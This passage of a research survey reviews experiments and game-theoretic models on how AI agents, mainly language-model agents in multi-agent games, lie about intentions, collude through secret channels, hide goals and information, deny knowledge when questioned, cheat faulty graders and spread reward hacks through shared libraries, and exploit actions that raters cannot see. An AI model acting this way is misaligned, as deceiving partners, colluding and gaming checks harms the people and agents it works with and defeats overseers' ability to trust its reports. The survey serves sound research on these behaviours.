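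Two cases are too few to support a conclusion about scarcity, and the agents may have faced little of it. DeepSeek-R1's robots died after 3.3 days on average with 8.3 units of food left, and GPT-4o's died after two days with 12 units left. They starved because they didn't eat, while more than half of their food remained. The differences between the models may be real, but the experiment doesn't show how any of them behaves when food is about to run out.

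### The same lake with a different agent

The fishery in the worked example follows the rules of a test that Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, gave to five language agents. The researchers used copies of Qwen3-32B, some of which they had trained further on invented documents about people who use AI chatbots. The models they call prosocial were trained on documents that described these users as mainly helping others, and the models they call antisocial were trained on documents that described them as mainly exploiting others.

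Five ordinary agents kept the lake's fish from running out for the full 12 months in all five runs. When a prosocial agent replaced one of them, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. With an antisocial replacement, none of the 15 did, and the fish lasted 3.7 months on average. The antisocial agent took 23.3 tons in the first month, while the other agents took 10 each.

These agents could not understate their catch, because the game revealed everyone's catch at the end of each month. The antisocial agent lied about its intentions instead. It privately planned to mislead the others in the first month of every run, and in 82% of the months that followed a promise, it caught more than it had promised. In one run, an antisocial agent called Luke took 30 tons and then agreed to a limit of 10. It planned to take 12 the next month, because such a small excess would look like "a minor oversight". It later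 told the others that the overfishing was unintentional, and did the same the following month.

Most of the damage in that run came from the first catch, which Luke made openly. It left 30 tons of fish in the lake. The stock then grew to 60 tons, but five catches at the agreed limit of 10 tons would have left only 10. Luke's lies helped the overfishing continue, but the limit was far too high to save the lake even if Luke had kept to it.

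A collapsed stock is poor evidence that an agent lied, because stocks also collapsed in runs with little or no planned deceit. Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on writings about misaligned AI. When this model replaced one agent in a group, it hardly ever planned to mislead the others and often described its own catch as cooperative, yet 10 of its 15 groups failed to last the year. Even groups made up entirely of prosocial agents lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs. Further training sometimes left the models unable to answer in the required format, which may explain some of these failures.

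Every agent had the same lake, rules and instruction to maximise long-term income. The ordinary agents therefore also had an incentive to overfish and hide it, but they kept to 10 tons. A shared stock sometimes makes deception profitable, but how an agent responds depends heavily on its earlier training.

### Secret alliances in a card game and a shared orchard

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) uses one purely competitive game and one with a shared resource. In Liar's Bar, four players lay cards face down and claim that the cards match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, four players collect apples that grow only while a shared river is clean enough. Any player can spend time cleaning the river, or freeze a neighbour for five steps.

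The researchers offered an agent one of two tools, either a private channel to one partner or a secret strategic hint for the pair. They described each tool as unfair to the other players, and both partners had to consent. Ten of the 12 models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but both often accepted when a more neutral description didn't mention the unfairness. With that description, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time.

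Four small open models then played with the tools. In Liar's Bar, agents with the private channel told each other what cards they held and promised not to challenge each other. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their scores tripled from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. Their bluffing rate rose only from 43.9% to 51.4%, so most of the gain came from bluffs that their partners did not challenge. In Cleanup, the two players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing others, and their scores levelled off while the allies kept earning points.

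Zeng and Rudzicz also measured how equally the four players shared the rewards. Their index is 1 when all four score equally, and it would fall to 0.5 if two players took everything and split it evenly.

| | No secret tool | Private channel | Secret hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.694 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.786 |

Equality fell further in Cleanup with either tool, though it had also started higher. Secret cooperation between two agents can evidently do at least as much harm around a shared resource as in open competition. The comparison doesn't show that sharing the resource made the harm greater, because the games differ in almost everything else, including how players score and how early the tools became available, and each condition had only three random seeds. The researchers also set up the secret arrangements themselves, so the acceptance rates measure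 how readily a model joins one when offered. Nobody offered the agents in the settlement simulation such an arrangement, but the competitive ones still withheld information.

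## What agents can see of one another

The competitive agents in the settlement simulation could hide what they found because their teammates couldn't see into distant regions. What an agent can conceal depends on which of four things others can see: the state of the world, the agent's actions, its messages, and its identity, including its record.

| | If others cannot see it | If others can see it |
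|---|---|---|
| State of the world | An agent can keep a find to itself or invent one | Others can check reports against the facts |
| Actions | An agent can break a promise without anyone knowing | Others can compare promises with conduct, but an agent's behaviour also gives away what it knows |
| Messages | An agent can tell each partner a different story | Listeners can compare the stories |
| Identity and record | A liar can start afresh with each partner | Partners can discount a known liar, but an exploiter can also pick out trusting partners |

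Revealing one of these doesn't reveal the others. When Kumar and colleagues showed everyone's catch, the antisocial agent lied about its intentions instead. Visibility can also help the selfish agent, as name tags did in the negotiation study by Cao and colleagues.

### Hiding a goal while moving in the open

An agent may be able to hide its goal even when others can watch it. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice on a five-by-five grid. In each game, one of the two top corners gained her a point and the other lost her one. Only Alice knew which was which, so a second agent, Bob, had to work it out by watching her.

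The researchers measured how much Alice gave away by the mutual information between her goal *G* and her action *A*, the measure that Lowe and colleagues applied to messages and actions. It equals the drop in an observer's uncertainty about the goal:

*I*(*G*; *A*) = *H*(*G*) − *H*(*G* | *A*)

Here *H*(*G*) is the entropy of the goal before the action, and *H*(*G* | *A*) is the average entropy remaining after it. With two equally likely goals, *H*(*G*) is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose Alice starts in the middle of the bottom row. Her shortest routes all take four steps up and two sideways, so she can choose when to turn.

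| Alice's first step | Uncertainty left | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always sideways, towards the goal | 0 | 0.69 |
| Up or sideways, with equal probability | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Always up | 0.69 | 0 |

In the middle row, Bob learns the goal if Alice steps sideways, but he learns nothing about it if she steps up. All three policies can reach the goal in six steps, so Alice can hide it without taking extra steps.

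Strouse and colleagues trained Alice to maximise her expected reward plus β × *I*, calculating the information separately for each position on the grid. A positive β rewards her for revealing the goal and a negative β for hiding it. With β at −0.025, a step that fully reveals the goal loses her about 0.017 points. This is small compared with the one point she gets for reaching the goal, but enough to decide between equally short routes. Alice learned to go up as far as she could and turn only when she had to. With a positive β, she revealed the goal on her first step.

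The researchers then froze Alice's behaviour and trained Bob. He took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it. With β at zero, his time was in between, but closer to his time when she revealed it. These comparisons use the best of ten Bobs for each Alice, so the difference is less likely to come from a Bob who failed to learn.

In a second game, Alice needed a key to open a door. She could take a key that fitted only the right door, or a longer route to a master key that didn't reveal which door was right. When training rewarded hiding, she learned to take the master key in about half of the runs. Bob won or tied much less than half of his games against the Alices that learned this, compared with nearly all of his games otherwise.

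This method produces concealment but not misdirection. An Alice who always set off towards the wrong corner would reveal her goal as fully as an honest one, so a negative β would penalise her equally. The researchers wrote the hiding into the reward, so it did not arise spontaneously. Alice trained alone and had no rival to hide from.

### A reward for creating false beliefs

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) rewarded misdirection directly. Their game had four blue soldiers, one red and one green. The blue team knew where a general was and had to drag him to the edge of the map, which took at least two soldiers. Red had to find and shoot the general, while green gathered wood. Players could see only a few squares around them and had no way to communicate except by moving and shooting. Only red could see the team of any player in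 view.

Red received an extra reward for actions that would mislead others about its team. It first had to estimate what the others thought it could see. Shooting towards the general, for example, gives red away only to someone who thinks red knows the general is there. Red then estimated how likely a player of each team would be to take the same action in that situation, and used Bayes' rule to predict how an observer's belief would change. If π<sub>*z*</sub>(*a*) is the probability that a player of team *z* takes action *a*, and *P*(*z*) is the observer's belief that red belongs to team *z*, the belief that red is red changes by a factor of

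ρ = π<sub>red</sub>(*a*) / Σ *P*(*z*) π<sub>*z*</sub>(*a*)

The extra reward is −ln ρ, so it is positive when the action makes red look less like red.

For example, a blue observer who knows only the team sizes gives any other player a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. Suppose a red player would walk to the trees 10% of the time, a green player 60% and a blue player 20%. The average weighted by the observer's beliefs is 26%, so ρ is 0.10/0.26, or 0.38. When a red player walks to the trees, the observer's belief that the player is red falls from 20% to 8%, and the player earns 0.96. Now suppose a red player would shoot towards the general 50% of the time, and a green or blue player 2% of the time. When a red player shoots, the belief rises from 20% to 86%, and the player loses 1.46.

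Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with this reward and four without it. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to players' true teams when red had the reward, and 0.707 when it did not. Using head counts alone would have given 0.659, so the researchers conclude that the rewarded red players left blue worse informed than head counts would have. The evidence for this is weak because the two 95% confidence intervals overlap and both include 0.659.

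Misleading blue did little to help red win. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 to 10, so it still lost more than four games in five. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against the rewarded red players but eventually did just as well.

Red did not learn to deceive without the extra reward. Green learned to deceive even though it never received the reward and had no stake in the general's fate. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red began to imitate green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green, so green had to hide its team to survive. If so, an agent with no rival of its own can learn to conceal its identity because of how others react to what they see.

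### Vague answers under suspicion

Language agents in hidden-role games can also talk. Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* with Llama 3.2 playing every role. In the game, impostors secretly kill crewmates, and the survivors meet to discuss whom to eject. A classifier labelled 91.2% of the deceptive utterances as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal statements, and only 2.2% as false. For example, an impostor might admit it was near a storeroom but say it hadn't really seen what happened.

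Players may have given vague answers rather than specific false alibis because of what other players could see. Players saw only what happened in their own room, so anyone who had been in the right room could contradict a specific false alibi, but a vague answer gave them nothing to contradict. Milkowski and Weninger instead emphasise that safety training penalises outright falsehoods more than hedging. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations because it did not vary what players could see.

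Vague speech increased with the number of ejections (correlation 0.57), but no type of deception predicted which side won. The researchers therefore describe vague speech as defensive. This is plausible, but games with more ejections tend to have more meetings, and so more opportunities to be vague. The classifier may also have labelled some ordinary talk as deceptive, since 98% of utterances were suggestions or instructions. It labelled only 0.7% of deceptive utterances as concealment, but it was limited to what players said, and every survivor was asked to speak under the rules.

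### Seeing neighbours and the shared stock

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* placed 20 GPT-5-mini agents in a game where they built up industry and weapons, attacked one another, and drew on a shared natural resource. The game ended for everyone if the resource ran out. Agents could see their neighbours' industry and weapons in only half of the 96 runs.

Attacks nearly tripled when agents could see their neighbours, yet the share of the stock that survived rose from 3.5% to 22.6%, and about twice as many runs ended in coexistence. On average, 55% of agents survived in both conditions. Each combination of settings had only one run, but the pattern held at every starting level of the stock.

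An agent that can see its neighbours' weapons can judge which of them it can safely attack, which would explain the increase in attacks. The stock may have been better preserved partly because of these attacks, rather than because agents showed more restraint. A successful attack destroyed weapons on both sides, and weapons drained the stock unless an agent had enough green industry to offset them.

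In later runs, agents could see their neighbours and also announce whom they would attack next. Their actions didn't match their announcements in 44% of cases when the prompt didn't mention lying, and in 65% when it permitted lying. In most mismatches, an agent announced an attack but then attacked a different target or didn't attack at all. Agents rarely promised peace and then attacked (0.4% to 2% of announcements). Some mismatches may have been changes of mind, but the higher rate when lying was permitted suggests that many were deliberate.

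The researchers also told some agents how much of the shared stock remained. The overall rate of false announcements stayed between 65% and 70%, but agents made more empty threats and less often announced one target and attacked another. With a large starting stock, the share left at the end fell from 73% to 57%, perhaps because agents who knew that plenty remained used it less carefully. These results contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that the information reduced both depletion and lying.

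### Private messages and trusted announcements

In the settlement simulation, Shi found a higher rate of deception in private messages than in public ones in all three types of group.

| | All aligned | Mixed | All competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive share of public messages | 24.9% | 18.6% | 16.3% |
| Deceptive share of private messages | 40.3% | 27.9% | 43.7% |
| Number of private messages | 231 | 111 | 87 |

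The gap was widest among competitive agents, which had the most to gain from misleading a single rival. Shi suggests that language models have learned from human writing to treat public statements as more accountable, even though this game didn't track reputations. But the agents chose which channel to use, so private messages may have covered different subjects, such as places the sender hadn't visited. Aligned agents also showed a gap despite having no reason to mislead each other, which makes this explanation more likely. There were also only about 38 deceptive private messages across all 50 competitive games. A better test would have agents write their messages first, tell them at random whether each would be public or private, and then let them revise.

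Public messages don't protect an agent that believes them too readily. In another of Shi's experiments, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, and each announced whether it would order a cheap or an expensive meal before choosing. A Llama 4 Maverick agent dining with four GPT-5.2 agents tended to order the cheap meal when the others said they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. The Llama agent averaged 0.82 points per round when it announced first and 0.23 when it announced last and had more false assurances to act on. Each agent would have earned 2 points if all five had ordered the expensive meal.

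### How visible work spreads a tactic

Agents that can see one another's work can also copy it. The evidence here concerns cheating, not concealment. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 Gemini agents were told to prove 71 mathematical conjectures without cheating. Whenever an automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to a library that all the agents could read.

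The agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a flaw in the grader. The trick for exploiting it spread through the shared library, and within 27 minutes no problems were left. Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated. About a quarter objected by checking others' work, refusing to take part or filing complaints. The library and message board therefore helped agents both copy the trick and expose it, but exposing it did not stop it in time.

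The DeepMind study had no comparison group without a library. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) includes such comparisons. It used programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

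A cheat that had been caught could still lead other agents to cheat if they could read it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. A rejected entry still shows working code that passes the faulty test, so these agents probably cheated partly because they had learned how. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted.

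Honest agents can use the same visibility to discourage cheating. In one experiment where the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, a teammate's warning in the group chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. The warning had much less effect once the record marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated. A successful way of hiding information might also spread through a shared record, but neither study tested this.

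### When visibility helps and when it moves the hiding

Sometimes it is enough for agents to know that somebody has information. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in a game with four players and four rooms. Three rooms held food and the fourth was a "death room". A player scored 2 points for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing it with one other player, 0 for sharing it with more, and −1 for entering the death room. One player knew which room was deadly. Its prompt described this knowledge as secret but did not instruct it to deceive.

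In the basic game, the other players didn't know that anyone had this information. The informed player deceived them in 73% of runs, under a broad definition that included staying silent. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 usually proposed the death room to another player, while Grok 4.6 usually kept quiet or went along with a plan that put someone else there.

The researchers then told all four players that one of them had the information, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. It stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The number of runs that the researchers classified mainly by a false statement rose from 1 to 42, out of 392 in each version. In 39 of those 42, the informed player denied having the information when asked. Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of the 42.

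This partly fits the theory of silence described earlier, but that theory assumes that agents can't lie, and the informed player here could. Once the others began asking questions, the informed player had to reveal the room, refuse to answer or deny knowing it, and different models made different choices.

The announcement also made honest warnings more useful. In the basic game, at least one uninformed player entered the death room in 88% of the runs where the informed player was honest. After the announcement, this happened in 1 of 229 such runs. Different models were honest in the two versions, which may explain some of the drop, but the drop is too large for that to be the main reason. Players probably had more reason to believe a warning once they knew that somebody was informed.

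An agent can also hide things from whoever grades it. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games (2026)*, raters saw only part of what agents did. Training agents for task success raised deception to nearly 100% on all three tasks, because agents could improve their results through actions that the raters couldn't see and so didn't penalise. Showing the raters more of what the agents said would not have solved this if the forbidden actions had stayed hidden.

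More visibility therefore helps most when it exposes the fact an agent would otherwise hide and the others can act on it. If it exposes only a related fact, the agent may replace silence with a denial, or a false report with a false promise. Casey and colleagues could test this by telling every player which one is informed. The informed player would then gain nothing by denying that it knew the death room, but it could still name the wrong room. Only showing everyone the death room would rule that out.

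## Repeated interaction and reputation

A liar that others can identify pays for its lie only if it needs them again. Suppose a scout earns 1 unit a round for as long as it reports honestly and its partner believes it. One lie would earn it 5 units, but the partner would never trust it again and the scout would earn nothing more. If another round follows each one with probability δ, honesty earns 1 + δ + δ² + … on average, which comes to 1/(1 − δ). Honesty pays when

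1 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5

so δ has to be at least 0.8. At that value the two can expect to play five rounds, counting the current one. If the lie were worth 20 units, δ would have to be at least 0.95.

This assumes that the partner always discovers a lie. If it discovers a lie with probability *q*, the threshold rises to 4/(4 + *q*), which is 0.89 when the partner catches half of the lies and 0.98 when it catches a tenth.

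Silence is usually harder to detect than a false report, so repetition may lead an agent that lies to start concealing information instead of becoming honest. Suppose the scout can also choose not to report what it finds. This earns it 2 units a round. The partner notices only one time in ten, but then stops trusting the scout, as it would after a lie.

| Chance of another round | What earns the scout most |
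|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Lying at once |
| 0.67 to 0.91 | Keeping quiet until the partner notices |
| Above 0.91 | Reporting honestly |

When the chance is 0.8, honesty and lying both earn 5 units in total, while silence earns about 7. An experimenter who counted only false reports would see them stop once the chance passed 0.67, well before the scout had any reason to share what it found.

### Known endings and zero-sum games

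The threat of losing trust weakens if both agents know which round is the last. In round ten of ten, the scout has no reason to protect its partner's trust, so it lies if lying benefits it. The partner expects this and ignores the last report, whatever the scout's record. The scout therefore has no reason to protect that trust in round nine either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

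Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that reputation can still matter when players know which round is the last, if they are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs. If the partner thinks the scout might be one that never lies, the partner has some reason to listen after a run of accurate reports. This gives an ordinary scout a reason to report accurately.

This restraint is absent from two-player zero-sum games, however long they last. The scout above risks losing 1 unit a round, its share of the surplus that trust creates. In a zero-sum game, the scout would lose whatever its partner gained by believing an honest report. It would therefore gain nothing from future mutual trust, and the threat to withdraw that trust would not deter it.

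### Trust as an investment

Repetition can also give a dishonest agent a reason to tell the truth for a while. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives it doesn't know. An informant becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, and the theory describes when the informant benefits from exploiting that credibility to deceive.

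For example, suppose the partner thinks there is an 80% chance that the scout is a friend who always tells the truth and a 20% chance that it is a rival. When the partner believes a report, a rival gains the stake by lying and loses it by telling the truth. The stake is 1 unit in the first round and 5 in the second. A rival that lies in the first round gains 1 unit and loses its credibility, while one that waits loses 1 and then gains 5. Every rival therefore tells the truth first, so the partner learns nothing from an accurate first report about whether the scout is a rival. The partner is still right to believe the second report, which has an 80% chance of being true, but the accurate first report doesn't protect it from a rival's lie when the stake is larger.

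Actions can create false beliefs in the same way. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a repeated zero-sum game adapted from a 1992 survey by Shmuel Zamir. The simulation randomly picks one of two games, which the players repeat for 12 rounds. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and only the row player may know which game they are in. Neither sees any payoffs until the end, so the column player can learn which game it is only from the row player's moves. The table gives the row player's payoff, which is also the column player's loss.

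| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A straightforward row player picks the top row in game 1, because that row gives it a higher average reward. A column player that sees this infers game 1, chooses the middle column and loses nothing. The deceptive row player opens game 1 with the bottom row. The column player then infers game 2 and chooses the left column, which would be harmless in game 2 but makes it lose 4 points in game 1. The gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points, close to the 8-point gap in a round where the trick works. A more sophisticated column player that expected the trick chose the right column and won 2 points a round from the deceiver.

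Some misdirection helps the row player in this game even when the column player knows its policy. Suppose the row player always knows which game is being played. In game 1, it has a 3/4 chance of playing the top row in every round and a 1/4 chance of playing the bottom row in every round. It reverses these odds in game 2. A column player that sees the top row then puts the chance of game 1 at 3/4. Playing the middle column loses it 4 points a quarter of the time, or 1 a round on average. The right column also loses 1 on average (3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2), and the left column loses 3. The row player therefore gains at least 1 point a round on average. It would gain nothing against a competent opponent if its moves always revealed the game or never hinted at it. The false signals work because most of the signals are true, as with bluffing in Kuhn poker.

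An agent can also build trust and then exploit it in a mixed-motive game. In the other game that Alon and colleagues simulated, a sender offered a receiver a share of 1 unit in each of 12 rounds, and both got nothing if the receiver refused. The receiver had learned to refuse low offers from calculating senders, because they would then offer more, but to accept anything from a sender that made offers at random, because refusing wouldn't change its behaviour. The deceptive sender opened with a fairly generous offer to look random and then cut its offers sharply. It kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

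### How much deception can earn

Ahmadi and colleagues calculate the deception bonus by comparing two totals. Let *u*ₜ be the agent's payoff in round *t* when it plays the best possible sequence of moves against a particular learner, and let *v* be what it would earn per round from the best strategy it could announce in advance and stick to. Over *T* rounds,

deception bonus = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₜ at *t* = *T*) − *T* × *v*

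In most of their examples, the learner plays the move that would have earned it the most against all of its opponent's past moves. This is sensible if the opponent draws its moves from a fixed distribution, but otherwise the opponent can exploit the learner.

In one of their games, the deceiver chooses *a* or *b*, and the learner chooses *a*, *b* or *c*. The deceiver wins 1 point if the learner guesses the wrong letter and loses 1 if it guesses correctly. If the learner chooses *c*, the deceiver gets nothing and the learner gets a tiny guaranteed gain. When two options look equally good, the learner picks the one that comes first alphabetically. If the deceiver alternates between *a* and *b*, ten rounds go as follows.

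| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| Learner | *a* | *b* | *c* | *b* | *c* | *b* | *c* | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| Deceiver's payoff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the first round, the learner has seen only *b*, so it guesses *b* and loses to *a*. It has now seen *a* and *b* once each. Guessing either one would have broken even, so the learner chooses *c* for its tiny gain. The deceiver uses this harmless round to play *b* again, which makes the learner wrongly expect *b* next. The deceiver earns 6 points in ten rounds, the most any sequence can earn. The best strategy it could announce is to play *a* and *b* half of the time each, which earns 0, so the bonus is 6. Over 100 rounds, the bonus would be 51.

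The bonus depends heavily on the learner's weakness. This learner counts moves but ignores their order, so it never detects a simple alternation. A learner that did would predict every move correctly. Deception also earns nothing extra if the learner has one option that is best whatever the other side does, because false expectations can't change its choice.

Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the typical bonus by averaging over 500 games with random payoffs between −1 and 1 for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where each side's payoffs were drawn independently. It grew with the number of available moves in zero-sum games but stayed low and roughly flat in the others. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that independent payoffs often allow outcomes that benefit both players, which an agent can reach without deception. The bonus also grew roughly in proportion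 to the number of rounds, so a deceiver in these games had more to gain from a longer relationship.

These figures are the most a deceiver could gain if it knew its opponent's learning rule and worked out the best sequence. Trained agents may gain much less. Even approximating the best sequence against this learner is computationally intractable in general, including in zero-sum games, although it is manageable in small games. Earlier researchers also identified learning rules against which a deceiver gains no bonus.

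### Ten rounds of promises

In a repeated game, language agents that break promises can see the consequences. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents made their own promises, whereas the one-shot experiment assigned them. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of one of six games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced an action and then chose what to do. Afterwards it saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs, gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, and read its own assessments before making the next plan.

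In the main comparison, all agents in a group used the same model, which was GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick, and there were 20 groups for each model and game. The average share of broken promises over the ten rounds ranged from 0% for Claude in the Weakest Link game to 98.6% for Llama in the El Farol Bar game. The paper's conclusion presents this as the range for a single model, but Claude's highest average was 62% and Llama's lowest was 10%.

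| Promises broken in the first and last rounds | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (splitting a restaurant bill) | 90% → 92% | 100% → 21% | 96% → 98% |
| El Farol Bar (avoiding a crowd) | 46% → 43% | 39% → 27% | 100% → 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons (sharing a lake) | 86% → 71% | 95% → 41% | 31% → 7% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (somebody has to step in) | 10% → 33% | 60% → 58% | 98% → 70% |
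| Public Goods (paying into a common pool) | 97% → 5% | 100% → 8% | 89% → 90% |
| Weakest Link (the lowest effort counts) | 57% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 72% → 10% |

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns in how often models broke promises over repeated rounds. Some rates stayed high throughout, such as GPT-5.2's in the restaurant game and Llama's in the bar and public goods games. Others dropped almost at once. Claude, for example, broke every promise in the first restaurant round and 6% in the second. Rates fell more slowly for Claude in the lake game and for GPT-5.2 and Llama in Weakest Link. Only GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma broke more promises as the game went on.

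The rate fell by more than ten percentage points in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and game, rose by that much in one, and barely changed in the other seven. This is reasonable evidence that experience often makes announcements more honest, but weaker evidence that the prospect of future rounds does, because the published prompts include the history of the game but not how many rounds remain, or that any do. Agents that didn't know when the game would end also had no reason to save their lies for the last round, and the rates did not jump in that round.

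Shi and colleagues interpret GPT-5.2's rise in the Volunteer's Dilemma as learning to exploit volunteers. An agent earns 1 point if somebody else volunteers, 0 if it volunteers itself, and −5 if nobody does. If GPT-5.2 was trying to exploit volunteers, it did so unsuccessfully, since the group's average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last. More agents were backing out, and more often nobody volunteered. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-5.2 rarely planned these reversals.

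### Harmless broken promises and honest selfishness

In the restaurant game described earlier, the expensive meal is worth 10 points and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Everyone earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gains 3.80, and each of the others loses 1.20.

GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke nearly all their promises in this game, with opposite effects. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive meal every time and earned 2 points each. The Llama agents announced the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, and earned an average of 2.99. Each time a Llama agent did this, the other four diners each paid 1.20 less than if it had kept its word.

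The Llama agents' announcements were also almost perfectly informative, since an observer could have predicted the order by reversing them. This doesn't seem to have reassured the agents, whose average trust in one another was 1.07 out of 5. A count of broken promises doesn't distinguish a consistently reversed code from an attempt to mislead.

Llama's results in the bar game were similar. An agent that goes to the bar earns 10 points if fewer than half of the agents go and loses 5 otherwise, while an agent that stays home gets 0. Llama's agents averaged almost exactly 0 points, so they must nearly always have announced that they would go and then stayed home. This left room at the bar, but only one agent went, in one of 200 rounds. The agents may have made the announcements to keep others away, but if so, they almost never took advantage of this by going themselves.

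In the restaurant game, however, Claude's promises became more reliable without its agents cooperating more. Its average payoff stayed at 2 points, so the agents were still ordering the expensive meal but had mostly stopped claiming they wouldn't. GPT-5.2 changed in a similar way in the public goods game, where its share of broken promises fell from 97% to 5% while its contributions fell to less than a tenth of a token per agent. Claude's announcements in that game became just as reliable, but its contributions rose from nothing to about two of the five tokens. Honest announcements can therefore accompany either more cooperation or less.

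Repetition also did little to help an agent that trusted what others said. The lone Llama diner described earlier was no better off with Claude than with GPT-5.2. It averaged 0.02 points a round among four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62, and the gap lasted all ten rounds even though Llama saw every broken promise. This result is less general than the paper's summary suggests, because two Llama agents dining with three GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.85 points more than the others.

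### Studies that measure cooperation

Much of the research on repeated play is about whether agents help one another, which is little evidence of whether they tell the truth. Economic theory treats the two separately. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a patient player that announces its intended action to a series of short-term opponents and builds a reputation for keeping its word, whatever action it announces.

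In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let the players talk before each move. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. The models cooperated 94.5% of the time in the first two rounds and still 89.5% of the time in the last five.

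Theory allows this cooperation when players don't know which round is last, because backward induction requires a known last round. The experiment doesn't prove that hiding the end caused the cooperation, because no comparison group knew when the game would end. It also measured the models' moves but not whether their messages were true, so we can't tell whether they kept more promises than they would have in a single round.

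In the uncorrected records, cooperation falls to 76%, but most of that decline came from a technical fault. Some models used up their output limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as defection. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. The corrected figures exclude all such moves.

Another game in the same work does measure misdirection. Each player receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points, but the opponent can challenge it. A successful challenge moves 4 points from the bluffer to the challenger, and a mistaken one moves 2 points the other way. Over ten rounds, players with a 3 or less exaggerated 57% of the time in the first two rounds, 64% in the next two, and 52% in the last two.

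As we would expect in a mostly competitive game, repetition therefore didn't make the players honest. It also didn't bring them to equilibrium, where players with low numbers would bluff two thirds of the time. The wording of the instructions mattered more for GPT-4o-mini, which bluffed on low numbers 8% of the time under the original description and at least 65% of the time under two rewordings of the same rules. Claude Haiku stayed near 59% under all three.

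### Gossip between strangers

A reputation can restrain an agent even if it never meets the same partner twice, provided that word gets round. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with a donation game. A donor can pay *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The two then swap roles and move on to new partners, so the recipient can never repay the donor. With no fixed end, and if everyone can see past donations or hears true reports of them, agents can sustain giving when the weight γ that they put on the next round's payoff satisfies

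γ ≥ *c* / *b*

An agent that refuses to help saves *c* now but loses *b* in the next round, when its new partner refuses to help a known defector. If helping takes 1 unit from the giver (*c*) and provides 5 to the recipient (*b*), a weight of 0.2 on the next round's payoff is enough to offset the gain from refusing.

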